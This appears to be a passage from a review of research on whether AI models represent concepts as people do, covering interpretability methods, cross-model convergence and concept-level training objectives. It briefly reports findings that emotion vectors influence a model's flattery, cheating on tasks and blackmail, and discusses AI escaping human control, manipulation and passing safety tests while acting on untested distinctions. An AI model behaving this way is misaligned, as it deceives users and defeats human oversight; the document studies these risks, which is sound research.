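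The same method gives evidence of a hierarchy among concepts. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all four of *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cheetah* were also experts on *animal*. Across ten categories, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. When the researchers paired category names with members of other categories chosen at random, the share was between 3% and 15%.

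However, members of a category shared more experts with each other than with the category's name. For example, *motorcycle* shared more experts with *bicycle* than with *vehicle*. This supports the suspicion that the cosine between *robin* and *bird* is a poor measure of typicality.

Earlier researchers had activated expert neurons to steer what a model writes, but Fedzechkina and colleagues did not. Their results therefore show that concepts people find similar activate overlapping sets of neurons, but not whether the model uses the neurons shared by *dog* and *animal* to infer that dogs are animals.

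### How context moves a concept

A word's representation changes with its context, which may complicate steering with a single direction for each concept. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied these changes in 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's *displacement* is its representation in one of these five sentences minus its representation in the neutral one, which gives the direction and distance that the context moved it.

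Asking about feelings moved different words in different ways. The most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in displacements, whereas one direction would account for most of it if every word moved in the same way. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and words that people rate as concrete tended to vary less in the direction they moved. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

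The pattern of displacements was also similar across models. To predict how *justice* moves in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the researchers would find the words whose displacements in Qwen2.5-7B were most similar to that of *justice*, then average those words' displacements in Llama, giving more weight to closer matches. In all three models they tried, such predictions were better than those made after shuffling the weights used in the average.

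Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are flexible because context moves each one differently, and stable because the relations among them persist. Their main evidence for stability is that different models have similar relations in the same context. This is not quite the same as one model keeping its relations when the context changes, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested by varying the number of examples before a definition. They found that LLaMA3-70B's similarity table hardly changed after the first couple of dozen examples. Neither result shows that context moves concepts in models as it would in people. The only human data Hu and colleagues used were the concreteness ratings.

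### Representations that change what a model does

Anthropic's work on emotion intervenes on concepts inside a model as well as reading them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions along which activations vary a lot in emotionally neutral text.

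The researchers first checked what the vectors respond to. A message about a dog that had died that morning activated the *sad* vector, although it contained no word for an emotion. In a message about taking a painkiller, changing the dose from safe to dangerous changed the vectors' activity, though the rest of the wording stayed the same. The vectors therefore respond to what a situation means, not only to emotional vocabulary.

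The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the *blissful* vector tended to have high scores (*r* = 0.71), and those that activated the *hostile* vector tended to have low scores (*r* = −0.74). This was only a correlation, so they steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the *blissful* vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over some alternative half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with the *blissful* vector added and 15% with the *hostile* vector added.

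Across the 35 vectors Sofroniew and colleagues tested, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (*r* = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors' ordinary activity is related to their causal effect. But a single dimension running from pleasant to unpleasant could produce much the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the model uses 35 separate concepts in its choices. The researchers also report that the vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail. They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

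The result indicates that an emotion representation can be active, and influence a choice, in a conversation where nobody has named the emotion. Chlapanis and colleagues found that chatbots seldom mention emotions when they list what a word brings to mind, but these lists may be a poor guide to what the models represent.

In another Anthropic project, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduced the Jacobian lens. As part of finding these concepts, the lens estimates an activation's average causal effect on later output across many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

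According to Anthropic, these representations help produce the model's answers in reasoning tasks, and the model can use the same one for different purposes. Once *France* is active in the J-space, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. This comes closer than a similarity score to what psychologists mean by having a concept, since people also use one concept of France to answer different questions. But most of what the model does, including writing grammatically and recalling simple facts, doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

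The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of conscious access in people. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The finding about reuse doesn't depend on the answer.

### Features that depend on the random seed

A feature with a recognisable label may be partly a product of the tool that found it. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and if its features were the model's own units, a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of some 131,000 features recurred across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features are more reproducible than the individual features.

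Suppose a model's activations for animals vary in two dimensions. One autoencoder might describe this plane with a feature for birds and another for mammals, and a second autoencoder with features for flying and for size. Both reconstruct the activations well, but only the first appears to show that the model divides animals as people do. The plane is evidence about the model, but which features an autoencoder uses to describe it depends partly on its random seed.

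The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed, which weakens studies that pick out a recognisable feature from a single autoencoder, including the search by Chlapanis and colleagues for features that track human ratings. Intervening on a feature strengthens the evidence, because a direction that changes the model's output has a real effect however researchers found it. But an intervention doesn't show that the direction is the only or the most natural way to divide the space, and some critics argue that researchers mistake statistical patterns for real things. An obvious precaution is to repeat the training with several seeds and keep only the features that recur.

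### Human concepts in a chess model

Chess players have explicit concepts, such as controlling the centre or posting a knight where enemy pawns can't attack it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six of these concepts in a model that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The model has 270 million parameters and 18 layers. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using positions that experts had sorted by concept.

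In the early layers, the best probes identified concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would score about 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model shifts from human concepts to "alien" ones as it computes its move.

The scores from early layers may be weak evidence of the model's concepts. Those layers stay close to the description of the board, and whether pawns are advancing on one side is often clear from the board alone. Comparing the scores with those of a probe trained directly on the board, or on an untrained copy of the model, would show how much the model's training contributed.

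The low scores in deeper layers are also ambiguous, because a probe can miss information that is there. The most complex of the three probes received the activations for the whole position, including those the simpler probes used, so it could in principle have reproduced the logistic-regression probe exactly. But it scored 12 to 17 points lower on ordinary chess positions, so it must have missed information that the simpler probe found. All three probes could miss information in deeper layers in the same way. In those layers, the model may also have replaced a general description of the position with whatever it needs for the current move.

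Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places on the back row. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost between 1 and 12 percentage points on these positions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. The drop could also come from the probes, which may have learned to rely on features peculiar to ordinary positions.

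The study did not intervene on the concepts, so it can't show which of them influence the model's moves at any layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) used a different method on another chess network and found nearly the opposite. It worked out which moves each layer would choose and scored them on concepts that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. The preferences were erratic up to layer 5 and stable from layers 6 to 10. The chess evidence shows that a strong network doesn't have to keep human concepts in an easily readable form at every layer, but it doesn't establish a general drift away from them.

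### Whether models converge on the same representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title alludes to Plato's cave, with pictures and texts as shadows of the same objects. If different models did arrive at the same representations, those representations would presumably reflect something beyond the quirks of one model.

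Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions in their main experiment. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision model's representation space, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model's representation space. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, although the highest was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one and to arrive at simple solutions.

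They also derive convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations occur close together. Its best representation gives two observations *a* and *b* an inner product equal, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions. Models of both kinds then learn the same similarities. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, real pictures and texts don't match up like this. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech.

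Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated representations. They also have more layers, so the score reported for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to be high by chance. The researchers estimated these effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best-matching pair.

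After this correction, the correlation between model quality and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart items are.

Even the agreement about neighbours is rather coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores between two language models or two vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The agreement between vision and language was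 stable only when they enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, keeping it at the nearest 1%.

These disputes are partly about what convergence means. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that Huh and colleagues claim a very strong kind of agreement, but their evidence is shared neighbours, which is one of the weakest kinds. The evidence supports convergence on broad categories between image and text models, and much finer agreement among models trained on the same kind of data.

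Similar data may be enough to explain that finer agreement. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract rules for building sentences but different words and low-level rules. They trained a separate model on each language, then gave the models translations of the same sentences. The models' middle layers had similar neighbourhoods, even though neither model had seen the other's language. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more rules. Models can therefore become alike because their data has a similar structure, even without access to anything beyond that data.

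### Moving a representation from one model to another

Even if two models have similar representations, one might not be able to use the other's. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by moving activations between models. Given "The capital of Germany is", the first model answers "Berlin". The researchers replaced its activations at "Germany" with a second model's activations at "France", converted to the first model's space. The transfer counted as successful if the first model then answered "Paris".

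The conversion is a form of Procrustes analysis. If *z* is the donor's representation, and *μ*ᴬ and *μ*ᴮ are the average representations in the donor and the recipient, the converted representation is

*μ*ᴮ + *sR*(*z* − *μ*ᴬ),

where *R* is a rotation and *s* a single number that adjusts the scale. The researchers fitted both on fewer than 5,000 facts per pair of models, then tested them on facts about other subjects.

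The experiments covered 12 base models from eight families, in 20 pairs, and 16 kinds of facts, such as capitals and authors. The median success rate for transfers between models was 41%. Even swapping in the recipient's own representation of "France" succeeded only 55% of the time, so the transfer achieved about three-quarters of what a single swap could. Random and shuffled rotations never succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. More flexible maps seldom did better than rotations, so it is unlikely that the fitting created the match. A rotated representation also let recipients answer 18% of questions about facts they had stored but could not recall on their own.

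This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the recipient's later layers could use the donor's representation. But it suggests only that the models share a way of identifying the subject of a fact. The main test used only facts that both models could already recall, and the recipient supplied the answer from its own parameters. All 12 models also learned from text, so the experiment doesn't test convergence between text and pictures. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, goes beyond this evidence in inferring that companies are spending billions to make copies of nearly the same AI.

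### Agreement among models and agreement with people

None of these comparisons between models includes human data. Two models could agree so closely that a rotation maps one's representations onto the other's, while both differ from people, for example by placing robins closer to bats than to penguins. Strong agreement between two models implies only that their scores against human data will tend to be similar, whether high or low.

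Models trained on much the same text should share its omissions as well as its structure. If writers seldom describe how a movement feels, every model trained on their writing will lack that information. The 21 chatbots that listed associations for abstract nouns resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing language models with vision models. Six language models ranked the similarities between detailed captions of pictures from the same category almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The vision models' rankings of the pictures were also consistent with one another, but differed from the language models' rankings.

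People wrote the text that language models learn from, which is a good reason to expect some human structure in what the models learn. We can measure how much only by comparing models with data from people, and similarity between models is not a substitute. Huh and colleagues found that vision models that do well on more tasks are more similar to each other. In a different set of vision models, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy at classifying images and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. Vision models therefore seem able to become more alike as they improve without becoming more like people.

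## Why human-like concepts might make models more reliable

Vision models can improve at their tasks without becoming more like people, so the value of human-like concepts needs explaining. The usual argument is that a model with such concepts will tend to handle new cases as people intend. People specify tasks and values in their own concepts and can give only a few examples, so they rely on the model to work out the rest. How it extends the examples depends on which cases it treats as similar, so a model that groups cases differently than people do can fit every example and still get a new case wrong.

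*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. It shows that ignoring differences between the person's concepts and the machine's can lead to systematic mistakes about values. Suppose a robot with no concept of a slippery floor sees someone walk the long way round a wet one. It may conclude that the person likes long walks, and seeing the same thing again will make it more confident. The paper's remedy is for the machine to infer the person's concepts and values together. A later paper by Rane and colleagues, *Concept Alignment* (2024), argues that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can try to align their values.

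### Two learners that agree on every example

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) used a list of 50 everyday actions. Four of them can illustrate the problem. Suppose someone teaches two learners that stealing a coin from a shopkeeper is bad and that going to a concert with your daughter is good. Each learner judges a new action by the example it finds more similar. The similarities in the table are invented.

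| Learner | New action | Similarity to stealing (bad) | Similarity to the concert (good) | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusing to pay a taxi driver | 0.8 | 0.1 | Bad |
| A | Paying for a coffee | 0.2 | 0.7 | Good |
| B | Refusing to pay a taxi driver | 0.3 | 0.6 | Good |
| B | Paying for a coffee | 0.7 | 0.3 | Bad |

Learner A groups actions by whether they wrong someone. Learner B groups them by setting, with coins and shops in one group and trips out in the other. Both get the two original examples right, since every example is most similar to itself, but they disagree about both new actions. Correcting B about the taxi would help only with actions that B considers similar, and might lead it to condemn taking taxis at all.

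### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, calculated how much such a mismatch should slow learning down. In their model, a teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student only through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the cat than to the car". The student interprets each comparison using its own similarities. If the two disagree on a share *ε* of comparisons, it is as if the teacher were speaking over a noisy line that reverses that share of the answers. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

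*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*).

With perfect agreement, *C* is 1. If teacher and student disagree on 10% of comparisons, *C* is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers to learn the same amount. At 30% disagreement it needs more than eight times as many, and at 50% it learns nothing, because the answers are no more informative than coin flips.

When disagreement exceeds 50%, *C* rises again. If the disagreement rate is known, a student that disagrees with the teacher on 90% of comparisons can reverse every answer and learn as fast as one that disagrees on 10%. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with fast learning from people when a model's representations are very similar to or very different from human ones, and the slowest learning in between.

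Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They compared the models' representations with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then trained simple classifiers on those representations to recognise 100 categories of object from 1 to 80 examples of each. The five most human-like models did far better than the rest, and the five least human-like generally did better than the five closest to average.

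The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested the models on unusual pictures. The table shows how often the models' first guess was right.

| Pictures | Five most human-like models | Five closest to average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because they fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

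These averages may exaggerate the effect because they don't account for some models being better at recognising pictures in general. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accounted for this in an analysis of all 491 models. They correlated performance on the unusual pictures with the squared distance of each model's human-likeness from the average, which is large for both the most and the least human-like models. The correlations were between 0.11 and 0.24, so most of the variation in robustness has other causes. Human-likeness was more strongly linked to learning from a single example, predicting about 20% of the variation. The link was weaker for pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures in the similarity judgments.

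### What the U-shape means for the argument

If the U-shape is real, making a model more human-like does not always improve it. A capable model with unusual representations could get worse as it became moderately human-like, and improve only if it became much more so. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary. They suggest that where a close match is impractical, it may be better to avoid human-likeness altogether.

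However, the experiment doesn't quite test the theory. The theory puts the lowest point of the U where a model agrees with people on half of all comparisons, as a model with unrelated representations would. The analysis puts it at the average agreement of the models tested. These points are the same only if the average model agrees with people no better than chance. That is unlikely, because earlier work surveyed by Muttenthaler and colleagues found significant correlations between vision models' representations and human similarity judgments.

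The least human-like models were therefore probably not reversing people's comparisons, and may have done well for some other reason. Every model in the BEiT family, for example, had very low human-likeness but learned well from few examples. A few unusual designs like BEiT could account for much of the less human-like side of the U. The evidence that the most human-like models do best depends less on the theory, but it is still a correlation across models that differ in many ways.

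### Learning human values by trial and error

Wynn and colleagues tested the argument on values, and in some experiments they changed the representations directly. They asked 200 people to rate the similarity of every pair among 50 actions. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100, with each person judging one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty.

The learner faced a bandit problem, in which it chose one of ten available actions at each of 1,000 steps and received a reward close to people's average rating of that action. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues then stopped the learning and had it choose among the other 25. They counted an action as bad if people had rated it below 50.

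The learner used a fixed table of similarities between actions to predict the ratings of those it hadn't tried. In the simplest version, its predictions are

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*,

where *y* lists the ratings received so far, *K* contains the similarities among the actions already tried, and *K*\* contains the similarities between those actions and the new ones. A new action therefore gets a prediction based mostly on the ratings of the actions that the table treats as similar.

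In simulations with made-up ratings, the researchers corrupted a perfect similarity table by varying amounts. The more they corrupted it, the lower the learner's rewards and the more bad actions it took. Beyond a certain point, it did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity. Their theory of this learner also lacks the second arm of the U, where performance would recover, because the learner uses its table as given and cannot detect that its similarities are reversed. A model whose representations are very unlike people's can be expected to learn well from people only if something corrects for the difference.

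For the human ratings, Wynn and colleagues took similarity tables from 20 language models. These tables' correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest. More human-like tables led to better choices among the untried actions for nine of the ten qualities, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.63. They didn't help with difficulty, and the researchers suggest this is because difficulty depends so much on who is doing the action.

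For morality, the benefit depended mainly on the similarities between tried and untried actions. When the researchers measured human-likeness only on pairs of one tried and one untried action, it correlated at 0.77 with the learner's reward on untried actions, compared with 0.50 for pairs of tried actions. This fits the argument, since a learner can find out about familiar cases directly but has to rely on similarity for new ones.

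The evidence is less clear on whether human-like representations make the learning itself safer. For six qualities, learners with more human-like tables took slightly fewer bad actions while learning, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.20. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, they took slightly more. Wynn and colleagues report that these bad actions were mostly rated just below 50, and that the same learners took far fewer of the worst actions. If so, their learning was safer in the way that matters most, even though they took slightly more bad actions overall.

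Two further checks support a causal reading. First, when the researchers moved each language model's table gradually towards the human one, the learner improved on every measure. Second, they had the learner learn the number of characters in each description instead of people's ratings. On this task, the learner earned more while learning with a table based on length than with the human table (80 to 70). When it was learning morality ratings, it earned 80 with the human table and 44 with the length table. Human-like similarities therefore help with learning what people value, not with learning in general.

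These results come from a simple learner that cannot change its similarity table. When Wynn and colleagues asked nine chatbots to choose the actions themselves, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and human-likeness was only weakly related to their rewards (a correlation of 0.10). The task was too easy for chatbots, perhaps because their makers had already trained them to follow human preferences. A harder test would need to use values that the chatbots had not learned.

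Both studies are fairly old for this field, and neither shows that a more human-like language model is more reliable in ordinary use. Later evidence from vision models also supports a link, but it too is correlational. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that models that generalise better also tend to match brain activity and one another more closely. A more direct test is to train a model towards human judgments, as *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) did with odd-one-out choices.

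### Whether a model with unfamiliar concepts can be safe

Models might still be reliable without human-like concepts. Some vision models do their task well using distinctions that differ from ours, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI could likewise be safe without sharing human concepts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but will lead to disaster once the systems are powerful enough. In his reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that the drives may well be alien but disputes that disaster follows. He calls motivations "human-like" if they are built from human-like concepts, whatever the goal. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would count if it shared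 the human concept of a paperclip.

Carlsmith's main example compares a system motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts apply differently in some possible cases, but perhaps not in any where dishonesty would be dangerous. People's concepts of honesty differ too, and two friends who disagree about far-fetched examples can still trust each other in an emergency. Carlsmith also compares the schmonesty system to an image classifier, which can be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a person but still recognise unfamiliar cats well enough to be useful.

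The argument depends on what the system does with the concept. Recognising an unfamiliar cat takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the extreme case will find any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith accepts that a system that tries to shape the whole future according to slightly wrong values could be disastrous. He prefers one that follows instructions and rejects dangerous actions, a task more like recognising cats. Such a system needs to reject those actions only in the situations it meets, and it can make odd mistakes elsewhere if they are harmless.

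It is hard to know which situations those will be and how the system will behave in them. People can safely show a classifier thousands of strange pictures and count its mistakes, but they can't safely give a powerful system a real opportunity to escape human control to see whether it does. In another essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this the central challenge, because the test would carry the risk it was meant to rule out.

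His answer is to study how systems generalise in safe situations until researchers can predict what they will do in dangerous ones. He grants that alien concepts make such predictions harder, and that we would be more confident in a system if we knew it classified things just as people do. Human-like concepts would therefore give people some reason to trust a system in cases they can't test, though not the only possible one. The vision results suggest that such concepts wouldn't guarantee reliability, since even the five most human-like models misclassified 40% of the photographs chosen to fool models.

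How close the match has to be also depends on the concept. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that killing people or lying about one's motives is easy to recognise as wrong, so a rough match may be enough to rule it out. Manipulation is harder to recognise, because a very capable system could influence people in ways nobody has considered, and it would have to decide which of them count as manipulation. It would need a concept close to ours and would also have to extend it to new cases in a way we would endorse. Two systems could start with the same concept and extend it differently, much as philosophers do.

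A model could also pass every safety test and still act on a distinction that none of the tests covers. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, while safety tests check for things people can specify, such as deception or harmful intent. Their mathematical argument shows only that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. They acknowledge that whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones is an empirical question. They also propose that researchers could locate a model's representation of such a distinction, change it and measure the effects without being able to say what it means, so researchers might still be able to monitor unfamiliar concepts to some extent.

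### What copying human concepts could cost

Human concepts include human mistakes. People once classed whales as fish, and a model that copied their similarity judgments would have predicted that whales have gills. A model can also copy social prejudices. If people judge nurses to be more similar to women than to men, a model trained to match those judgments may apply the same association when assessing job applicants. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that human-like representations may reflect or even amplify such biases. Their measure of human-likeness also averages over many people and may not represent any one of them, so it is unclear whose concepts a model should copy.

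Human concepts are not much use for some problems. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples, where they think a model should match the physical or mathematical laws involved rather than people's intuitions. They illustrate the value of shared representations with a sixteenth-century alchemist who learns little from a modern chemist's demonstration because he misunderstands what the substances are. The chemist represents people in this comparison, but people may be closer to the alchemist in their understanding of proteins. A model that learned to represent molecules as people do could therefore lose distinctions it needs.

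A model might avoid these drawbacks if it could use human concepts to interpret a request and other concepts to carry it out. Someone who asks for a safe drug needs the model to share their concept of safety, including which side effects they would consider unacceptable, but the model doesn't need to share their intuitions about which molecules are alike.

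## Training models to predict concepts instead of single tokens

Changing what a model learns to predict might make its concepts more human-like. Next-token prediction treats a synonym as a mistake. If the text has "mom", training penalizes the model as much for predicting "mother" as for predicting "Tuesday". A *concept-level objective* rewards any of several expressions of the same idea. Researchers who propose such objectives argue that next-token prediction teaches models the wording of a text when they should be learning its meaning.

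The complaint is fair for a single sentence but weaker for a large body of text. If writers use "mom" in 60% of similar sentences and "mother" in 40%, a model's average penalty is lowest when it gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Next-token prediction therefore teaches a model how often and where people use each word, including that they write "Mother Nature" rather than "Mom Nature". It doesn't teach the model that "mother" is wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that models trained only on next tokens can also be well calibrated about meaning, so that their confidence in an answer, however worded, is a good guide to whether it is right.

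The remaining objection to predicting single tokens is that it is inefficient. Each sentence shows the model only one acceptable word in a given position, so the model needs many texts to learn the alternatives that a list of synonyms could provide at once.

### Two ways to reward a synonym

Two papers from 2026 replace the single correct word with a set of acceptable ones. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, average the log-probabilities of the acceptable words. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, add up the words' probabilities first and then take the logarithm. If *t* stands for each of the *n* acceptable words in turn, the two penalties, or losses, are

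averaged loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*)

summed loss = −log Σ *p*(*t*).

(The published formula for the averaged loss has no minus sign. This must be a slip, because a model that minimised it would avoid the acceptable words.)

The difference is easy to see with two words. Suppose the text has "placed", and "attached" would do as well.

| Probability of "placed" | Probability of "attached" | Next-token loss | Summed loss | Averaged loss |
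|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 2.42 |

The summed loss depends only on the words' total probability, which is 0.8 in every row, so it stays the same however the model divides that probability between them. The averaged loss falls as the split becomes more even, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when each word has a probability of 0.5.

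This makes the averaged loss sensitive to mistakes in the list of synonyms. If the list contains a word that doesn't fit the sentence, a model that rightly gives the word a low probability gets a high loss, as in the last row. Under the summed loss, the model can give the bad word almost no probability as long as it gives enough to the good ones. The averaged loss also pushes the model towards an even split between synonyms, even where writers choose "placed" nine times out of ten.

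The formula for Zhang and colleagues' loss doesn't encourage the model to spread probability over several words, though they describe it that way. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. If training adjusted those scores directly, the summed loss would raise each acceptable word's score in proportion to the word's current probability. In the first row, the score of "placed" would rise three times as fast as the score of "attached", widening the gap between them.

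In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues mix the summed loss with the standard one:

total loss = (1 − *λ*) × next-token loss + *λ* × summed loss.

At *λ* = 0 this is ordinary next-token prediction, and at *λ* = 1 the original word has no advantage over its synonyms. At *λ* = 0.5, the total loss is 0.37 for the first row of the table and 0.57 for the second, so the model still gets a lower loss by favouring the word in the text. The method also switches off the summed loss when the acceptable words have a combined probability above 0.6. All three rows exceed that limit, so they only illustrate the formula. In training, the models reached the limit less than 1% of the time.

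### Synonyms and broader terms in Llama 3

Iyer and colleagues briefly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, abstracts of scientific papers, abstracts of New York Times articles, or a mixture of the three. All of the text was newer than the model, so none of it could have been in Llama's original training data.

For each noun, the researchers collected either synonyms or broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". They took these words either from WordNet or from a chatbot version of Llama that was given the whole sentence. They then trained models either with the averaged loss or with next-token prediction on several copies of each sentence, each with a different noun as the correct answer. These choices gave eight training methods, which they applied to four collections of text to produce 32 concept-trained models. They also trained eight baseline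 models on repeated copies of the original sentences.

Finally, Iyer and colleagues fine-tuned every model on seven benchmarks. Five involved recognising emotions, hate speech, spam, fake news and logical fallacies. The others were SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They report that the concept-trained models consistently outperformed all the baselines.

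Their published scores do not support this. The table gives each group's best and average accuracy on five of the benchmarks, with the averages calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Best of 32 concept-trained | Best of 8 baselines | Average, concept-trained | Average, baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 86.7% | 85.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| GLUE | 85.7% | 83.4% | 72.9% | 66.8% |
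| SNLI | 85.5% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 82.5% |
| Fake news | 71.8% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Logical fallacies | 54.7% | 52.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% |

A baseline has the best score on SNLI, and another baseline ties with the best concept-trained model on hate speech. A concept-trained model scores best on the other five benchmarks, but there are four times as many concept-trained models as baselines. If concept training made no difference, the best of the 40 models would still be a concept-trained one 80% of the time, or on five or six of the seven benchmarks. Average scores don't favour the larger group in this way, and the baselines have the higher average on three of the five benchmarks where a concept-trained model scores best.

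The scores also vary too much for small differences to be meaningful. One method, which used copies of sentences with synonyms from the chatbot, scored 52% on logical fallacies after training on scientific abstracts and 10% after training on news. On SNLI, several concept-trained models scored about 35%, roughly what a model would get by always giving the same one of the three possible answers. Fine-tuning used only about 800 examples per benchmark, so some models may have failed to learn the task. There may also be fewer than 32 independent results, because two models that should have learned from different lists of broader terms have identical scores, to four decimal places, on six of the seven benchmarks.

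An undated earlier draft of *Beyond Tokens* drew a more modest conclusion, that all the fine-tuned models performed similarly, with the baselines slightly ahead on GLUE and SNLI and the concept-trained models slightly ahead on less popular benchmarks. The draft's baselines scored much higher. Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on GLUE with no extra training beforehand, scored 86.6% in the draft but 33.7% in the published version. The draft's score is higher than any in the published table, as are its scores for the same model on SNLI and emotions. The two versions give identical scores for Llama before fine-tuning, so the test questions are probably the same. The concept-trained models' published advantage on GLUE is therefore probably due more to the baselines' poor fine-tuning than to concept training.

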